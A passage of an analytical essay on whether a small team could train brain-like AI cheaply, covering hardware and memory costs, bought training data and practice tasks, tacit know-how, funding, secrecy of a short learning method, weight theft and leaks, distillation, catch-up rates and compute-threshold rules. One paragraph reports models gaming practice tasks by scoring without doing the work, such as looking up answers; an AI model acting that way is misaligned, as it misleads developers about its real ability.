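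In 2023 a blogger called DaemonicSigil wrote a longer rebuttal, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. Another reader wrote in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* that the rebuttal was in the right direction but had not seriously engaged with the technical details. Cannell limits his claim to conventional computers and accepts that exotic designs could do better.

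The energy dispute matters less for a small team than it seems. Byrnes points out that a machine using 1,000 times as much power as a 20-watt brain would use about $2 of electricity an hour. If Cannell is right, better hardware won't let a brain-like AI use vastly less energy than a brain, but a team could still afford to run one.

Cannell's argument about memory is a bigger problem. A chip can calculate quickly only if it can fetch its numbers quickly. An RTX 4090 can do about 10¹⁴ operations a second but can fetch only about 10¹² bytes a second. Training a language model avoids this by processing many pieces of text at once, so that each weight fetched is used in many calculations. A mind that has one thought after another can't do this. Chips also handle brain-like networks badly because most of the possible connections are missing. A brain stores information in the synapses that use it,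 so it has very little to fetch.

Cannell estimates that running one brain-sized network at human speed would take about 100 RTX 4090s. An H200 fetches data almost five times as fast, so about 20 of those might be enough. A team with 300 H200s could then run about 14 such networks at human speed, or one network 14 times faster. At that rate, 32 years of experience would take more than two years and cost about $17 million. The table above assumes the same brain speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s but gives 10 days and $210,000. The 80-fold difference comes entirely from how well the method suits the chips.

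A commenter on Byrnes's post raised a related problem. Storing the network's 68 trillion connections at one byte each would alone fill the memory of about 850 H100s. Cannell estimates that training would take around 1,000 graphics chips.

Byrnes replies that the brain has far more connections than it has information, and that most of what a person knows sits unused at any moment. If the brain runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of it does about 3 × 10¹² FLOP in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought, while two passes through GPT-3 take about 3 × 10¹¹. He would expect the brain to get more thinking out of each operation if its extra connections were there to save computation, and it doesn't seem to. Cannell puts GPT-3 closer to 8 × 10¹¹, which makes the two about equal given the uncertainty. He adds that the brain's language areas learn from perhaps 100 times less text than GPT-3, and he thinks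 the extra connections make that possible.

Byrnes has since moved partway toward this view. In his 2024 corrections he wrote that a learner may need much more capacity than it ends up using, because it has to keep track of a huge number of unlikely guesses in case one turns out to be right. He thinks this affects less than 1% of the brain's signals, so he kept his estimate for running an AI. But the extra capacity matters most during training, which a small team would have to pay for. If training needs 1,000 chips, the team could rent them for about $72,000 a day, while a large laboratory could use 1% of the chips it already has.

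## What would a small team lack besides hardware?

A team that could afford to train a human-level system might still lack good training data, experienced people, money to keep going, and chips to run the finished system. Anyone who expects AI to learn as people do can reply that such a system would need less of all this, though that is more plausible for some of these shortages than for others.

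### Text, expert examples and practice tasks

A small team could easily get ordinary text, because so much of it is free. In 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, trained a language model called SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, on 11 trillion tokens of web pages, code and mathematics. Anyone can download most of that text. Hugging Face thinks choosing and cleaning the data matters more than the design of the network, and the right choice isn't always obvious. Adding a huge archive of scientific papers can make a small model worse, because the papers are so specialized and so unlike everyday writing. But a newcomer can copy a good mixture instead of discovering it, because Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) explains how the team mixed its data.

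Material that people write only for money is harder to get. Mercor, an American startup, hires professionals to write it for AI companies. ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese account of these workers, describes a project on which hundreds of people made up questions for a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer good. Each example took several hours. AI companies want such lists because a computer can check whether a program runs but not whether a financial analysis is good. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October. At that rate, if each example takes a lawyer three hours, 10,000 examples cost $12 million.

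A small team with money could buy the same kind of data that OpenAI and Anthropic buy from Mercor, whose customers also include young laboratories. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which summarizes reporting by The Information. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

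Reinforcement learning needs practice tasks, each with a program or a second model to grade the result. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people in the business about these tasks. In a typical one, the AI has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates on a copy of Airbnb's website. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and exclusive rights cost four or five times as much. The simulated websites cost extra. SemiAnalysis puts a simple one at about $20,000 and says OpenAI has bought hundreds, while one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a good copy of Slack.

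Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, at 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

If developers reuse each task five times, the total is $2,400 per task. A thousand tasks would cost a team $200,000 to $2 million to buy and another $2.4 million to use. Mechanize sells practice tasks, so it has a reason to argue that laboratories should spend more on good ones, but the arithmetic is reasonable.

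Quality may be a bigger problem than price. Models find ways to get a high score without doing the task, such as looking up the answer, and developers need many rounds of fixes to stop them. Tasks also have to be the right difficulty, because a model learns nothing from one that it always fails or always passes. Some buyers want a model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories pay up to about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complete recording of someone doing a piece of work, and that some have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess.

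Nobody has a good measure of how much this data adds to a model's ability. Mertens and colleagues found that the identity of the developer explained 14% to 34% of the differences in test scores between models, depending on which models they compared, but that share combines the effects of data, engineering and help from larger models. Efficiency among models from the same company also varied much more on hard mathematics (186-fold between the top and bottom tenths) than on general knowledge, possibly because some developers bought or made data for mathematics. Epoch AI points out that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the likelier explanation.

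A small team can get some of the benefit cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI found that about 4 billion tokens of DeepSeek-R1's answers are enough to pass on much of its reasoning. At $15 per million tokens, those would cost $60,000. A model with 32 billion weights trained this way scored 73% on a hard mathematics contest, against R1's 80%, but one with 1.5 billion weights scored only 29%. Distillation helps a team catch up, but it's much less useful for getting ahead, since the stronger model has to exist first.

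A system that learned like a person would need far less text. By Cotra's measure, the largest K2-Horizon model trained on about 5,000 human lifetimes' worth. A system that needed only one lifetime's worth could get it from a public library, which would remove a barrier that is already small for a small team.

The reply is weaker for practice tasks, because people need those too. Children spend years with teachers who set and mark exercises, and a new lawyer learns from a senior colleague's corrections, which is roughly what AI companies pay Mercor for. AlphaZero could learn without human examples because the rules of chess determine who won, and most jobs have no such rules. A brain-like system might learn from one correction instead of 64 attempts. Somebody would still have to teach it law, but perhaps at the cost of training one employee, and only once if its copies share what they learn.

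### What training logs record and papers don't

SmolLM3's training log shows that even an experienced team can struggle to find the cause of a problem. Hugging Face had tested its design in small experiments, but training speed dropped repeatedly during the main run on 384 chips. Moving the data to storage inside each machine didn't help, and the same drops appeared on a single machine. The team eventually found that the software feeding text to the model was building an index that grew with the planned length of the run, so short tests had barely shown the problem.

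The replacement software made the loss noisier, because it read long files from start to finish and one bad file of code could fill a whole batch. The team shuffled the data and started again. Two days and a trillion tokens later, SmolLM3 was doing worse than an older Hugging Face model with about half as many weights. The new model was too big for one chip, so the program had split it across two, and both halves had started from the same random numbers. Fixing this took a couple of lines of code, but the team had to throw away the run so far, which would have cost about $55,000 at $3 per chip-hour.

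The loss had looked normal throughout. Hugging Face noticed the problem only because it had saved test scores from the older model at the same stage of training, and it found the cause within a day because it had already tested nearly everything else. Lewis Tunstall, who works there, similarly tells students in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that matter never reach the published paper.

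Training on more chips brings more problems. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the training of a Korean model on 504 chips in 63 machines. A storage bottleneck appeared only when about 60 machines ran together, and tests on two to four machines had not revealed it. Over 73 days the engineers ran 224 training sessions, and three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the cases in which a machine had to be left out. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 run, on 16,384 chips, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a team with 300 chips would have about one interruption a week, which is annoying but manageable.

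At the smallest scale, the faults are ordinary programming problems. *HobbyLM* (2026) describes a model with a billion weights that trained on four rented H200s in about 76 hours, for $1,167. At first, every launch froze before the first step. Training started after the developers removed two lines for an experimental feature the model didn't use and switched to another rental company.

Companies pay a lot for people with this experience. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It also estimates that Anthropic spent about $2.9 billion on staff in 2025 and $4.1 billion on compute for research. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. But pay is a poor measure of how much know-how a project needs, since companies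 also pay to keep good people away from competitors, and DeepSeek has stayed close to the leaders while paying lower salaries. Hugging Face thinks two or three people with enough compute could now do the main training run for a model like Llama 3.

That is possible partly because so many teams now publish their mistakes. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) lists three ways in which a large model's training became unstable and the measurements that caught each one early. The run had only one loss spike, while the largest K2-Horizon model had far more. In August, a US national laboratory ran a course on the subject, where *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) covered failures, restarts and what they cost.

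AI models are picking up some of this skill too. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides unwritten knowledge into three kinds, following the sociologist Harry Collins. The first is detail that authors assume their readers already know, which an AI agent can often recover from the code of earlier papers. The second is a feel for the work, which the agent approximates by running its program and fixing what fails. The third is habits shared by a whole field, which the agent has to find by comparing many projects. On 40 recent papers, the agent's programs came within about 10% of the original results on average.

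Judging a run before it finishes is harder. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 language models the first fifth of each of 682 real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. The best models were slightly better than standard curve-fitting on smooth loss curves and much better on the noisy curves of reinforcement learning. None could reliably predict which runs would fail. But a small open model trained on public training logs matched the best large model on loss curves, so at least part of an experienced researcher's skill at reading training curves can be learned from records.

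### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known argument that unwritten skill can hold back a dangerous technology, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed dozens of people from the weapons laboratories. Designers told them that computer programs only approximate a nuclear explosion, and that learning when to trust the programs takes years of comparing their predictions with real tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if the tests stopped and the designers retired, a country that wanted a bomb again would have to partly reinvent it, even if it still had the documents.

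Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb by 1945, but the Soviet Union didn't test its copy until 1949. Los Alamos had built the bomb in a little over two years, but Britain needed about five to build its own, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Britain and the Soviet Union also had to produce the plutonium. In the 1960s an American laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and after about three years they produced a design that experts considered workable.

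In AI training, as in weapons design, small tests can miss what happens at full size. Hugging Face and the Korean engineers both learned this during their real training runs. Experienced people also recognize trouble that they can't easily define, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that nobody has fully captured this skill in a program.

But failed attempts use far fewer resources in AI than in nuclear weapons development. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and at first kept the details of nearly all of them secret. Zhao and colleagues gathered 17,805 records of training runs from public sources for one paper. Software can also be copied exactly, while a machinist can't learn to shape plutonium by copying a file. A lack of know-how therefore slows a newcomer to language models by weeks or months and leads to some wasted runs, but it probably wouldn't stop a capable team.

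A new learning method would be different because nobody would have experience with it yet. Hugging Face advises beginners to start from a design that works, since researchers have already found its weak points through thousands of experiments, and a team that starts fresh has to find every problem itself. With a new method, the team would also have no older model to compare scores with, so a bug like the identical random numbers could make a good method look bad, and the team might abandon it.

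Byrnes's team would avoid some of this by training on about ten chips. Still, only one of SmolLM3's faults clearly came from splitting the model across chips. The growing index appeared on a single machine, and the badly shuffled data would have caused trouble at any size. But large companies would have no experience with the new method either, so any know-how the team built up would be an advantage.

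### What investors will pay for

Several small laboratories have raised far more money than the training runs in question would cost. The last column shows how many H100s each sum would rent for a year at $3 an hour.

| Laboratory | Raised | Chips for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Keen Technologies, founded by Carmack | $20 million (2022) | 760 |
| Noeri | $110 million (2026) | 4,200 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion (2025) | 76,000 |
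| Safe Superintelligence | $3 billion (2024–2025) | 114,000 |

Safe Superintelligence had about ten employees when it raised its first billion dollars. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever was one of AlexNet's three creators and later ran research at OpenAI. In November 2025 he said that a laboratory doesn't need the world's largest computer to show that a new idea works, since AlexNet and the Transformer needed so few chips. He also argued that the big companies' advantage in research is smaller than their budgets suggest, because they use so much of their compute to serve customers.

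Investors can back such a company even if they think it will probably fail. The 2025 investment valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion, which is roughly what the company is worth to someone who sees a 3% chance that it will reach $1 trillion. Investors can also hope that a larger company buys the team, as Google bought the team behind AlexNet.

Investors are mostly paying for a record of earlier success. Noeri's founders are two Stanford professors, Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin. Clark notes in *Import AI 482* that they have said little about their technology, but they do say they want models that keep learning after release, so investors will sometimes fund something other than a larger language model. An unknown group with a method that looks irrelevant would find it harder to raise money. It wouldn't need investors if Byrnes is right about a $10,000 training run, but if each attempt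 cost $2 million, it might run out of money before it had anything to show.

The money also doesn't last long for a team that tries to compete in every area. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese laboratory MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025, so Noeri's $110 million would have covered about three months of that spending. A laboratory that spends billions on chips is no longer a small team in the sense that matters here, even if it employs few people.

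A small team may soon be able to pay for AI agents in place of some experienced staff. FrontierML, a test that Clark describes in the same newsletter, gives an AI agent a small budget for compute and data and asks it to build a model for each of 21 tasks. With $200 per task, a human researcher gained 66.1 points and Opus 5.5 gained 58.8. With $10, they gained 56 and 45.4. The best open-weight model gained only 29.6 points with $200, so the team would have to buy this help from one of the laboratories it hoped to overtake.

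### Chips to run the finished system

Training produces one system, and the team would have to run many copies to do much with it. How many it could run depends on the same disputed figures as the cost of training. This table assumes H200 chips running at 40% of top speed and costing $3 an hour each.

| Estimate of what a human-speed copy needs | Chips per copy | Copies on 300 chips | Rent for 1,000 copies for a month |
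|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's upper bound, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 0.25 | 1,200 | $550,000 |
| Carlsmith's middle figure, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2.5 | 120 | $5.5 million |
| Cannell, who thinks memory speed is the limit | 21 | 14 | $46 million |
| The highest brain estimate, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 250 | 1 | $550 million |

Copies can work day and night, so 120 of them would put in as many hours as about 500 people. If the work divided up neatly, they could finish Byrnes's upper limit of 30 person-years in about three weeks, while 14 copies would need about six months. But their experiments would have to share the same 300 chips, which would slow them down. If the first version also needed 1,000 times more compute to run than Byrnes expects, in line with Greenblatt's guess about training, the team could run only one copy and would hardly benefit from its speed.

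The team could also sell the copies' work and rent more chips with the profit. If customers paid $50 an hour for each copy, the team would make about $3.7 million in the first month in the 120-copy case, where each copy costs $7.50 an hour to run. That would be enough to rent 1,700 more chips for the next month. But Cannell estimates that a copy costs about $62 an hour, in which case the team would lose money on every sale. The team would also need contracts and customers who trust an unknown company, and Byrnes doubts it would bother selling the work.

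HobbyLM's developers showed that renting a few dozen chips is easy, but renting tens of thousands at short notice is much harder because cloud companies sell a lot of their capacity in advance. A demonstration of human-level AI would attract investors, but signing contracts and getting the chips might still take weeks or months.

A large laboratory wouldn't have to wait. Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion in 2025 on running its models, enough to rent about 100,000 chips all year at $3 per chip per hour. If it had the method, it could run around 40,000 copies at Carlsmith's middle figure by reassigning chips it was already paying for.

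Running costs would fall with time. In response to an argument that these costs would be a lasting burden, Epoch AI points out that the price of a given level of ability has dropped quickly for language models. The team could also have its first few copies of the AI work on making themselves cheaper to run, which is probably the best use for them. How much this would help depends on how inefficient the first version was. A team that began with one copy and made it 100 times cheaper could run about 100 copies for the same money, still far fewer than a large company could run with the same method.

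## Could a short recipe be kept secret, and who could use it if it got out?

A small team would stay ahead of the large companies only as long as it kept its method secret. AI companies already work hard to protect their weights, but much of that protection wouldn't help keep a short learning method secret.

### What there is to steal

A model's weights are hard to steal partly because they are so big. Suppose a laboratory lets data leave a sealed research network at a rate of only one gigabyte a day.

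| | Size | Time to get out at 1 GB a day | What a thief would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learning method of 30,000 lines | 1.2 MB | Under 2 minutes | Data, and chips to train and run a system |
| Weights of a brain-like AI | 10 to 100 GB | 10 to 100 days | Chips to run it |
| Weights of the largest K2-Horizon model | 758 GB | 2 years | Chips to run it |
| K2-Horizon's pre-training text | 21.6 TB | 59 years | Nearly everything else |

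The size of the method assumes 40 characters a line, and the sizes for the brain-like AI come from Byrnes's guesses about how much a person knows. A company with customers sends out much more than a gigabyte of data a day, but its weights never have to leave, so it can watch for large files going out. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had started to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. A limit like that wouldn't stop the leak of a method short enough to fit in one message or for a researcher to remember.

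The best-known study of the problem is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organization RAND. It sets out five levels of security, from one that would stop amateurs to one that would stop the most capable governments even if they made the theft a top priority. RAND recommends keeping few copies of the weights, giving few people access, making it hard to copy the weights through the software that uses them, and watching for employees who might help a thief. RAND thought no company could reach the top level without help from national security agencies.

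RAND concentrated on weights because one file holds the results of all the compute, data and research that went into a model, so a thief who has it can skip the expensive work. But if Byrnes is right about training costs, anyone with the code and $10,000 could train a new system, and guarding the weights would achieve very little once the code got out. If training costs $200 million, the weights are still the most valuable thing to steal, and the code helps only people who have that much money.

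Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that laboratories were also protecting their unpublished methods badly. He thought the right methods could be worth as much as 10 or 100 times more chips, and he wanted laboratories to vet their staff and protect their offices the way governments protect state secrets. Such security slows research because people can't discuss problems freely with colleagues.

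A small team could keep the recipe secret more easily because fewer people would know it. Suppose each person who knows it has a 2% chance of letting it out in a given year. Ten people would have about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of keeping it secret for a year, while 500 people would have about a 1 in 25,000 chance. But a team of ten is unlikely to include a security expert and couldn't do much against a foreign intelligence service. Its best protection would be that nobody knew it was worth spying on, and it would lose that protection as soon as its system did something impressive.

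### A prosecution and a leak

In the best-documented theft of AI secrets, prosecutors said that Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. A later indictment put the total above 1,000. The files covered Google's own AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). While still at Google, Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large AI models.

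In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found him guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't proved that the engineer intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge upheld the other seven, although he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

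On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

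What Ding took is useful mainly to someone who can build chips or already has thousands of them, so a small team could do little with it. A short learning method would be easier to steal and much easier to use. Its theft might also be harder to prosecute. Ding's uploads left records that the government could count and show to a jury, while a researcher who remembers a method and describes it to a new employer may leave no record. Ding's case also took more than four years from the first uploads to the sentence, twice as long as the longest period Byrnes expects between the new method's first impressive result and superintelligence.

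A company can also leak its code by accident. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, in a routine update. Copies spread online within hours, and people began rewriting the code in other programming languages. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the update and asked websites to remove copies, but it had no way to get rid of them all.

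The leak did not let anyone build their own Claude, because the update did not include the model's weights or training code. Claude Code is the program that gives the model its instructions and runs the commands it chooses, so anyone who copied it still needed a model. The length of the code gave no protection, since half a million lines are easy to copy and share. If those lines had been a complete learning algorithm that needed little compute, the leak would have exposed everything Anthropic needed to keep secret.

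### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also learn from a model's outputs without taking any files. In September 2026 three US security agencies published an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of it to build competing models. Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique.

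Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times the amount that can pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. But people disagree a lot about how much this practice, called distillation, matters. One American official has called it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while people who know the Chinese developers describe it as one factor among several. Epoch AI guesses that it cuts the compute needed to match a broad set of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation also depends on access to the leading companies' models, and those companies could keep their best models to themselves or sell them only to customers they trust.

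Distillation copies what a model can do but not how it learned. If a small team sold access to a brain-like AI, a rival could train a language model on its answers. By Byrnes's account, the result would still be a language model and would lack whatever made the original special. So distillation is a bigger threat to companies with expensive language models than to a team with a secret learning method. But anyone who used the system would learn that such a system could be built.

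### How long a lead lasts

Knowing that a breakthrough is possible helps other labs a lot. Epoch AI compares this effect to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has a breakthrough, others know they can have it too and put much more effort into finding out how.

AlphaFold 2 is a good example because its predictions of protein shapes amazed biologists in late 2020, but DeepMind didn't publish the method and code until July 2021. By then a small team of academics, led from the biochemist David Baker's laboratory in Seattle, had come close to matching it. Epoch AI puts the delay at about seven months. In May 2024 DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in a paper but kept the code private. By that November several groups had built similar programs, including a few researchers at MIT who gave theirs away.

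OpenAI tried to keep more of its method secret with o1. When it released the first version in September 2024, it didn't publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users so that competitors couldn't learn from it. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model about ten weeks later and published a full method two months after that.

The teams that caught up in these cases were already close behind. Baker's group had worked on protein structure for decades, and DeepSeek had a strong language model and thousands of chips. Hardly anyone would be ready to copy a brain-like method, so the first team might keep its lead for longer. But Byrnes expects researchers to publish most of the ideas before anybody sees how important they are.

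Epoch AI also points out that a company with less compute wouldn't catch up at once, even if it learned a new method on the day of release. It might need three months to train a model, and the leaders would improve in that time. This delay protects a leader only when training is slow. Byrnes's ten chips running for two weeks do about 3,400 chip-hours of work, which a company with 1,000 chips could do in an afternoon if it could divide the work among them.

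### How cheap catching up becomes

Developers who match an existing AI capability usually need much less compute than the first to reach it. The highest well-known estimate of how fast this compute requirement falls comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), which uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, the paper fits a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any before them. The line's slope shows how fast the compute needed for that score fell.

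In the weighted average of the slopes, compute fell by 1.76 factors of ten a year:

10^1.76 ≈ 57 times less compute each year

12 months × log₁₀(2) / 1.76 ≈ 2 months for the compute needed to halve

The median slope was 1.21, which means the compute required fell 16-fold each year, halving about every three months. This is much faster than the usual threefold estimate, which covers an earlier period and leaves out everything developers do after pre-training. The author expected a drop of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

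This range greatly affects what a small team could afford. By one outside estimate, DeepSeek used 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $8 million.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Cost of matching V3.2-Exp a year later |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | $4 million |
| 3-fold | $2.6 million |
| 16-fold | $500,000 |
| 57-fold | $140,000 |
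| 200-fold | $40,000 |

The estimate has serious weaknesses. The yearly fall ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold for individual scores, and a critic said that this alone showed the method was unreliable. The same critic suspected that the high average came from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the author removed both, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the second objection.

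Other objections are harder to answer. Developers may have tuned newer models to the tests, or trained them on text that contained the questions. Reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to answering, where the study doesn't count it. Distillation from larger models, whose training the study also doesn't count, may explain some of the savings. These are good reasons to think that the compute needed for real abilities falls more slowly than test scores suggest. But the critic also thought threefold was too low, and forecast that the compute needed to match V3.2-Exp's score would fall about 13-fold over the following year.

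Catch-up rates apply only after somebody has reached a level of ability, so a team that wants to be first can use them to estimate how quickly others would follow. If the compute needed for brain-like AI also fell 20-fold in its first year, a training run that cost $2 million at the start of that year would cost $100,000 by the end.

### A shorter lead and more users

Easy copying would make it harder for one small team to take over an industry, or something bigger. It would also give the same ability to people nobody would have chosen to have it. Whether easy copying seems better or worse than secrecy depends on how much one trusts the first team.

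A careful team with a six-month lead could spend some of that time testing its system and making it safer before building a stronger one. If the method leaks in the first month, the team has to hurry, and so does everyone else. But if the first team is reckless or wants power for itself, a leak might be the only thing that stops it, because others could then build systems strong enough to resist.

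A leak would probably help large companies first. Epoch AI notes that the laboratories with the most compute also copy smaller ones, by reading what they publish and hiring their researchers. A company with 100,000 chips could begin training bigger versions immediately, while a student with one graphics card might have a working system some months later. The student matters as much as the company if small systems are already dangerous. But if being ahead depends on running many copies, the student hardly matters, and a leak would mostly move the lead from a small team to a large one.

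### The cryptography dispute

In late 2026 the largest AI companies had to decide what to do with short findings that could be dangerous. Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A faster way to solve one of them could fit in a few pages, and anyone who read it could use it if they had enough compute.

At first, Anthropic published what its models found. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

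The companies handled the next findings differently. On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced together that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the newest standards, which use different mathematics. They have restricted access to the findings and won't publish the methods or the exact dates of discovery. Ollie Whitehouse, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

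VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government about unexpectedly fast progress, in talks that began in the summer and stayed secret for months. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they might be able to with enough compute. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codemaking and codebreaking agency, asked them to pause the work, and it's unclear whether all of them did. One fear was that China would steal the research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, cites a New York Times report that the agency also wanted any further research confined to a small team that would work closely with it.

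The methods have stayed secret so far, but their existence did not. By late November there were rumors that AI had broken a major cipher. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi (2026) thinks many of them came from a misreading of Scott Aaronson, who had said that the laboratories were almost certainly holding back results. On December 2 the NSA called for faster upgrades to encryption and mentioned private disclosures from AI companies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared.

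Mallory Knodel, who writes about internet policy, thinks it is sometimes right to wait before saying anything. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) points out that a mathematical breakthrough doesn't necessarily break the encryption people use, though the rumors made it sound as if it did. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser is more worried about slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stopping legitimate researchers wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

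Goldwasser has good evidence, because two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so if only one had kept quiet, the other would still have known. Even so, secrecy makes sense here because it only has to last until people replace the vulnerable encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, though the rest of the internet will probably take longer. If the secret is a method for building a superintelligence, there is no replacement to move to. It would have to stay secret until somebody had worked out how to make such a system safe, and nobody knows how long that would take.

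Intelligence agencies have kept short ideas secret for a long time. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician at GCHQ, worked out what is now called RSA encryption in his head in one evening. The agency didn't admit it until 1997. But Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found the same method in 1977 and published it, so GCHQ had it to itself for only about four years.

### What compute rules would miss

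Many AI rules depend on training compute because it is easy to measure and very large training runs need data centers that are hard to hide. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

Byrnes's estimate of 2 × 10²² FLOP for training a brain-like AI is 500 times below the European threshold and 5,000 times below the Californian one. Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP is still only a tenth of the European threshold. Fast catch-up could also let language models fall below the thresholds. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 20-fold in a year, a follower could match a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train by using 5 × 10²⁴ a year later, which is below the European threshold.

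In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that once the new method is known and developed, tens of thousands of actors worldwide will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. He thinks a government would be only slightly better off if it knew the location of every giant data center and what code each one ran. Inspectors can visit a few dozen data centers, but not every office with a rack of chips.

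Some proposals set much lower limits. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published later that year would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require monitoring of runs above 10²², and put clusters more powerful than 16 H100s under supervision. Byrnes's ten-chip cluster would exceed the book's limit but not the treaty's limit on clusters. The treaty would require monitoring of a run of 2 × 10²² FLOP, but inspectors would have to know about it. Byrnes thinks one gaming card might be enough, which neither limit would cover, and Nvidia sells gaming cards by the million.

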